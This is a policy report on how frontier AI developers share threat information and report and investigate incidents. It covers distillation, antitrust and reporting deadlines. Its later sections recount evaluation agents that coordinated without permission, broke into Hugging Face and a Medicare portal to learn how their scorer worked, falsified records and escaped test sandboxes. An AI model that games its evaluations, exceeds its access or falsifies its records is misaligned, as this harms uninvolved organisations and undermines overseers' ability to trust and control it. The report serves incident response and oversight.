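The best-documented exchange concerns adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one without its developer's permission. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller text in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

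Copying is hard to spot because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts. The bill summary *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might look like a legitimate customer's heavy use. If the laboratories had split these exchanges equally among three developers, each developer would have seen only a third of them.

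Developers could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. However, changing a single word normally produces a different hash, so a careful copier would vary the wording.

Copying a model can increase systemic risk because the new model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also have a commercial motive. Bloomberg reported that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. The three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

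Even this exchange has been limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that antitrust concerns made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

### Why a company might keep quiet

Some invented numbers show why sharing is difficult even without legal obstacles. Suppose that each of six companies holds one warning. Sharing it costs the company 2, in staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and is worth 1 to each of the other five. For each warning:

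gain to the group = (5 × 1) − 2 = 3

But the company that shares receives none of that benefit and is simply 2 worse off. What it ends up with depends on the others:

| | The other five share | The other five keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The company shares | 3 | −2 |
| The company keeps quiet | 5 | 0 |

The company is better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, whatever the others do. If all six reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 3.

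Reciprocity can change the result if the companies expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose they exclude any company they catch withholding a warning, and each expects ten more rounds of sharing. An excluded company would lose 3 per round, or 30 in total, while withholding one warning saves it 2. Withholding would then be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 2 in 30, or about 7%. The real chance may be that low, because rivals rarely know what a company has found in its own tests. Excluding a company also leaves its users less protected, so the others might hesitate to do it.

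Anonymity reduces what a company loses by sharing a warning. If embarrassment and legal risk account for 1.5 of the 2 lost, a company that could leave its name off would lose only 0.5. It would still be worse off if it shared alone, but a much smaller incentive would persuade it. Anonymity also undermines reciprocity, because it hides which companies contribute nothing. An intermediary could deal with this by keeping a confidential tally of who has shared. With only six members, though, recipients might guess where a warning came from, especially if it described an unusual model.

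A legal duty to share warnings works if the expected penalty for silence is greater than the cost of sharing. In the example, if the authorities detected one withheld warning in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20. Some laws now require reports to authorities, but rivals benefit only if the authorities pass the warning on. Badly designed duties can also reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they tell each other if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. If that exposure raised the cost of a warning above 5 in the example, sharing would leave the whole group worse off, not just the company that shares.

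That calculation leaves out the public, who may gain far more than any developer from a prevented attack. Companies that consider only their own gains will therefore share too little, even if they trust each other completely. This is the best argument for a legal duty to share, at least for the most dangerous findings.

The example also helps explain why rivals cooperated against copying. A copied model can take customers from all of them, so a company that exposes the copier benefits too. If that benefit is worth 3, the company gains 1 overall by sharing, even when nobody reciprocates. A company that discovers its own model can help build a weapon gets no such benefit from telling others, and doing so may draw a regulator's attention. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that companies would share warnings about dangerous capabilities in their own models.

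### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or avoid competing on quality. Developers' lawyers are cautious about any contact that might look like such an agreement, and they have less official guidance than they once did. According to Just Security, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and a formal opinion on a specific plan often takes months. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

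Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than the companies fear. In 2014 the two agencies declared that it should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. In September, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a waiver, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

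Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. The 2014 statement covers technical information, such as traces of an attack and defenses against it, which closely resembles the Forum's first two categories. Mondaq cautions that the statement may not settle whether rivals can coordinate on capabilities or release dates. A warning about a capability of concern carries more legal risk than a jailbreak report because it can reveal what a competitor is about to sell. An agreement to delay a release is riskier still because it could count as an agreement to restrict output.

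Technical cooperation between rivals can also turn into an agreement to limit their efforts. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. AI companies could similarly agree not to add an expensive safeguard.

The main proposal in Congress is a Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or assistance in good faith on specified risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and theft by countries such as China. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department. The protection for sharing would not cover price-fixing, dividing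 up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for other purposes.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted "for the exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, and that any other purpose accounted for at most an insubstantial part of the action. This requirement is a sensible guard against abuse, but it could be hard to meet for exchanges about copying, which protect profits as well as security. The list of risks also omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess.

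Just Security argues that new guidance from the agencies would help but not be enough, because companies could still face private lawsuits and claims under state law. Its authors disclose that they helped develop the proposal, but precedent supports their argument. Congress passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity in 2015 because uncertainty persisted after the 2014 statement. The agencies should still issue guidance on jailbreaks and attackers without waiting for Congress, since that is the easier legal question.

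Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the bill on 23 July, together with a House version. By September lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The policy debate was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used *AI & Antitrust* (2026) to ask contributors whether safety cooperation on new releases needed special protection.

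### Liability, trade secrets and privacy

An antitrust exemption would leave other legal obstacles in place:

- Liability. A warning about a flaw could become evidence that the company knew of it before someone was harmed. Lawmakers could stop plaintiffs from using the warning itself as proof of fault while leaving them free to obtain the underlying test results. Companies would then not be punished for warning others, but they couldn't hide a known danger by reporting it either.
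- Trade secrets. A full account of a jailbreak may reveal how a company's filters work. The Forum's limits on use help, and the sender can often leave out details that recipients don't need to repeat the attack.
- Privacy. Information about suspected attackers is also information about people, some of them innocent. If six companies closed accounts on the strength of one mistaken warning, a user could lose access to most leading models at once. Each company should therefore check its own evidence before acting, and let the user appeal.
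- Export controls. Technical details about a dangerous capability may be subject to restrictions on what companies can send abroad. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that companies need guidance on this as well as on antitrust. He also wanted clarity about when information that they volunteer to the government could become public.

### How banks and utilities share cyber threats

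Banks, electricity companies and hospitals exchange warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each of which serves one sector. The financial sector's centre dates from 1999. A bank that detects a new attack can send the centre the attacker's network addresses or the fingerprint of a malicious file, and other members can then block them. Colour codes show how widely recipients may share a warning. The North American electricity centre belongs to the organisation that enforces the grid's reliability rules, so the centre keeps its work separate from enforcement. AI companies would need a similar separation if a regulator ran their warning exchange.

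The comparison with banks is closest for threats. A suspicious network address is as useful to an AI company as to a bank, and sharing it reveals little about the company's products. Jailbreaks are harder to handle. A bank can often block a malicious file automatically, but a developer may have to retrain a model or adjust a filter, then check that the change hasn't blocked harmless requests. The comparison mostly doesn't hold for capabilities of concern, because the danger comes from the company's own product.

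The sector centres also reach the organisations that will suffer an attack. If a new model can find flaws in water companies' software, those companies need to fix them, and none belongs to the Forum. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI, partly to counter distillation. Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than building new institutions. He is probably right about speed, but someone still has to connect the Forum to the sector centres. One candidate is the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include energy, finance and water companies. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that the Alliance has a two-way channel with the centres and issued guidance in November on preparing for AI-driven cyber threats.

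### Whether warnings spread dangerous capabilities

A warning can show people how to do what it warns about. Attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks if it leaked, and a company that learns how a rival's model became good at hacking might copy the method.

A developer can usually warn others about a dangerous capability without explaining the training that produced it. For example, it might tell them that its latest model can take over a small company network without help, and describe a test that would detect the same ability. Recipients would still learn that the ability is achievable, which could encourage a rival to pursue it. But they would probably find out at release anyway, with less time to prepare.

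Jailbreaks are harder to separate in this way, because recipients need the attack itself to test their models. Honest recipients will follow the Forum's restrictions on use, but the Forum's public accounts don't explain how anyone checks compliance. An outside auditor could examine who opened a shared file at each company and what they did with it. For the most dangerous biological findings, the sender could keep the material, test a rival's model through a controlled connection, and share only the result.

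### Whether the Forum is a closed club

All six members are large American companies. According to Just Security, neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption.

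Their criticism is strongest when large companies agree on common standards or delays, because they can choose terms that smaller competitors can't afford. It applies less to warnings, which don't oblige anyone outside the group to do anything. But if six companies share a warning about a jailbreak and fix it, while a seventh is left out, attackers will move to the seventh company's model and the public will be no safer.

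The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In the earlier example, if the group doubled to 12 companies, each warning would benefit 11 other companies instead of 5. Each new recipient would also add to the risk of a leak.

Limits on who receives a warning should depend on the kind of warning. Any developer that can show it will protect the information should be told about jailbreaks that work on its models, without having to join the Forum or pay a fee. Details of attackers could go to companies that have the staff to use them and proper controls on personal data. Only the most hazardous material needs to be restricted to a small group. Admission to that group should still depend on security and need, and someone other than the existing members should hear appeals.

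Foreign developers are harder to include. A Canadian or French company can keep a warning confidential as well as an American one, though export controls may complicate the exchange. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of copying and are unlikely to send them details of how they detect it. But Chinese developers release powerful models that anyone can download, so a dangerous biological capability in one of those models could harm people everywhere. An American company that found one could tell the developer what the model can do without revealing how it detects copying. If the two companies wouldn't deal with each other directly, their governments could pass the warning on.

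## Reporting incidents and investigating them with outsiders

Developers can choose whether to warn their rivals about a danger, but once a model has caused harm, they may have a legal duty to tell an authority. They also often need outside help to find out what happened. Several developers faced these problems at short notice in 2026, after their AI agents broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations during tests.

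### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting, and incident response, which people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction. Incident reporting follows a specific event and goes only from the developer to an authority. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. It begins as soon as someone notices the incident and involves the developer's engineers and lawyers, the victims, and any specialists they hire.

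Confusing the three leads to bad rules. A government that makes companies report incidents may have nobody who can act on the reports. A deadline that assumes the developer already knows the cause will produce unreliable reports. The Forum also wants to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. The concern is fair, but the Forum's members would have to file those reports, and OpenAI's experience in June and July 2026 shows how quickly a near miss can become an attack on someone else.

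### Deadlines and thresholds

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
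| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

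These periods generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring effectively gets more time. The EU Code deals sensibly with the Forum's worry about premature reports by calling for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The thresholds for reporting matter more than the deadlines. California's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, so California would probably require a report only if that exception applied. The EU Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better. OpenAI could argue that the Code doesn't apply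 because the model mainly responsible was never meant for the market, but the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Many worrying events fall below all these thresholds. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after a Reuters story about what OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct these investigations, or at least review them. Logging incidents would avoid flooding regulators with reports, but someone outside the company would need to be able to inspect the log.

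### How two companies discovered the same breach

Hugging Face detected the attack first, using AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the attackers' way in, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, though the company could not say whose it was.

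The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop its agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were communicating without permission, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut the system down, preserved its storage and added restrictions, but restarted its cyber evaluations on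 7 July.

An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise that the agents' communication was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The two companies compared their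 evidence and concluded within a day that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party five days earlier. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

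### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers and helped validate the technical findings. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, which examined how the agents had behaved and why, and published their own account. Their analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because of questions about the data and gaps identified in it. The investigators eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a copy of the message board that the agents had created. They also spoke in some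 depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. As a result, many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat.

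The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and all the reasoning they saw about tampering was about the scorer, not about deceiving people.

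OpenAI's account differs slightly in emphasis. It identifies agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to make their success look legitimate. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might help more.

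### What the investigators could not establish

METR and Redwood could investigate only seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen. The period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. Their report therefore explains a lot about what the agents did but very little about why OpenAI failed to stop them.

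They could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also did not study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The evidence was incomplete at first. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. On the investigators' third visit, it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, covering the agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators should copy this check, because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the data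 is complete.

The investigators could not read all this material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of it. It produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and they caught several serious errors. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, so the investigators were partly relying on a model involved in the attack to interpret the evidence. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

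The figures for agents and messages are probably close to the truth, because they come from records that the team could sample and check. The explanation of motives deserves less confidence, because it rests partly on excerpts that Sol selected, and Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol's summaries were too charitable.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had contained over 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

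### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found one in Australia. An internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
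|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

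Services Australia heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of it for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. It sent its notification to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government also took nine days to inform its senior cyber officials.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, so the direct harm may have been small. But the vulnerability remained open for those 83 days, and a criminal could have found it too. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. A victim that doesn't know about a breach can't repair the flaw,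 preserve its logs or check what else an intruder took.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which server its agent had entered and explained later, though its caution was reasonable, since a vague warning can cause alarm and waste people's time. It had told Hugging Face about the July breach on the day it found the connection. Kwon apologised to the inquiry and accepted that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

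The reporting rules in Europe and the United States would not have solved this problem by themselves, because reports go to a regulator or another authority, which then has to find and warn the victim. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a rule. The rule should require notice to both the victim and a central authority. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so the Medicare case was not unique.

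### When outside testing causes the harm

Outside evaluators can cause such incidents as well as investigate them. A realistic hacking test needs working tools and a convincing target, and a small mistake in the setup can give an agent access to real systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. By early September the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Meta and Google have also had incidents in misconfigured tests. The contractor involved was Irregular, the security company that assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI.

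A specialist contractor can build a better hacking test than many developers could, but it can also repeat the same mistake for several clients. The developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has checked the internet connection. Their contract should name one person who must confirm before every run that the agent can reach only its intended targets. It should also require the contractor to tell the developer immediately if the agent escapes, because the developer has the legal duty to report but the contractor may have the logs.

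Government testers have had similar trouble. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with access to the live internet, or about one for every six runs. One run can contain several such actions, so the share of runs affected may be lower. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in either. But these actions were too frequent for evaluators to treat them as rare accidents.

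Models often recognise a simulation, which is a good argument for testing them on the live internet. But the owners of the real systems have not agreed to take part. Evaluators should therefore start with a simulated internet and move to the live one only if they can't answer their question with the simulation. On the live internet, they should restrict which sites the agent can reach and have someone watching who can stop it. If those precautions make the test less realistic, evaluators should accept a weaker conclusion.

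### Whether earlier warnings would have helped

Better sharing might have prevented much of this, though that is partly an inference from the dates. Anthropic's earliest cases came before OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal, and an OpenAI team had also noticed unauthorised internet access before then.

Hugging Face's disclosure and its cooperation with OpenAI helped to identify the attacker, and OpenAI's search for similar incidents uncovered the Medicare breach. Both are good evidence that sharing information after an incident is useful.

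The case for prevention is weaker. Anthropic's tests began going wrong in April, but the company may not have known then, so it may have had nothing to share. If it had known and warned its rivals, OpenAI might have checked its own tests for the same problem, or it might have dismissed the warning, just as it underestimated its own alert on 27 June.

OpenAI's one early disclosure was on 6 July, when it told JFrog, which makes the software the agents had compromised, about a flaw the agents had used. The warning did not cover the agents' behaviour. Repairing one flaw was not enough, because by 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet.

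An earlier warning could plausibly have helped Hugging Face most. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had noticed the activity and reported it, Hugging Face could have searched for other exposed credentials, possibly including the 14 that agents found on 10 July. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the May activity, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed a chance to warn Hugging Face or did not yet know about the activity.

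The failure with the clearest consequences happened inside OpenAI. If the company had kept its cyber evaluations off after 5 July, the attack could not have happened when it did. A network for sharing warnings would not have helped while the people in charge misunderstood the evidence they already had.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

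California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, so the court orders and the claim on its profits matter far more.

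OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. No court has ruled on the claims.

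The alerts on 27 June and 5 July support the allegation that OpenAI had some warning. They don't prove that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on another company. The METR and Redwood report can't settle that question because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope.

The suit may also affect what other companies disclose. The 80 incidents come from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office and are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. If honest reports mainly supply material for lawsuits, developers will have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. Courts and regulators should therefore impose lower penalties when developers disclose incidents promptly and much higher ones when they conceal them.

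### Steps in a sound investigation

These cases suggest five steps, some of which will overlap:

1. Preserve the logs. Investigators should copy all relevant records to a system that the agents can't reach, before anyone cleans up. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a day after its agents had gained control of systems from which they could have altered it. The METR and Redwood team thought that significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.
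2. Notify those affected. The first message should say which systems the agent entered, what is still unknown and when the next update will come. The developer should contact the victim's security team directly and keep trying until someone replies. It should also alert the national cyber agency, and agree with the victim when to make the incident public.
3. Give outsiders the evidence. They need the complete records, private interviews with staff, and the freedom to look at events before and after the incident. They should be able to examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. If they use AI to read the records, at least some of the work should go to a model that had no part in the incident.
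4. Publish. OpenAI's report and the one from METR and Redwood appeared on the same day, so readers could compare them. Fortune (2026) puts them at 37 and 91 pages. Besides explaining any redactions, an outside report should state who chose its scope.
5. Verify the fix. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider could test the first claim by running the preserved transcripts through the monitor. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight about this incident, so the outsider should also try attacks that the company has never seen, and check whether the people who receive the alert actually stop the run.
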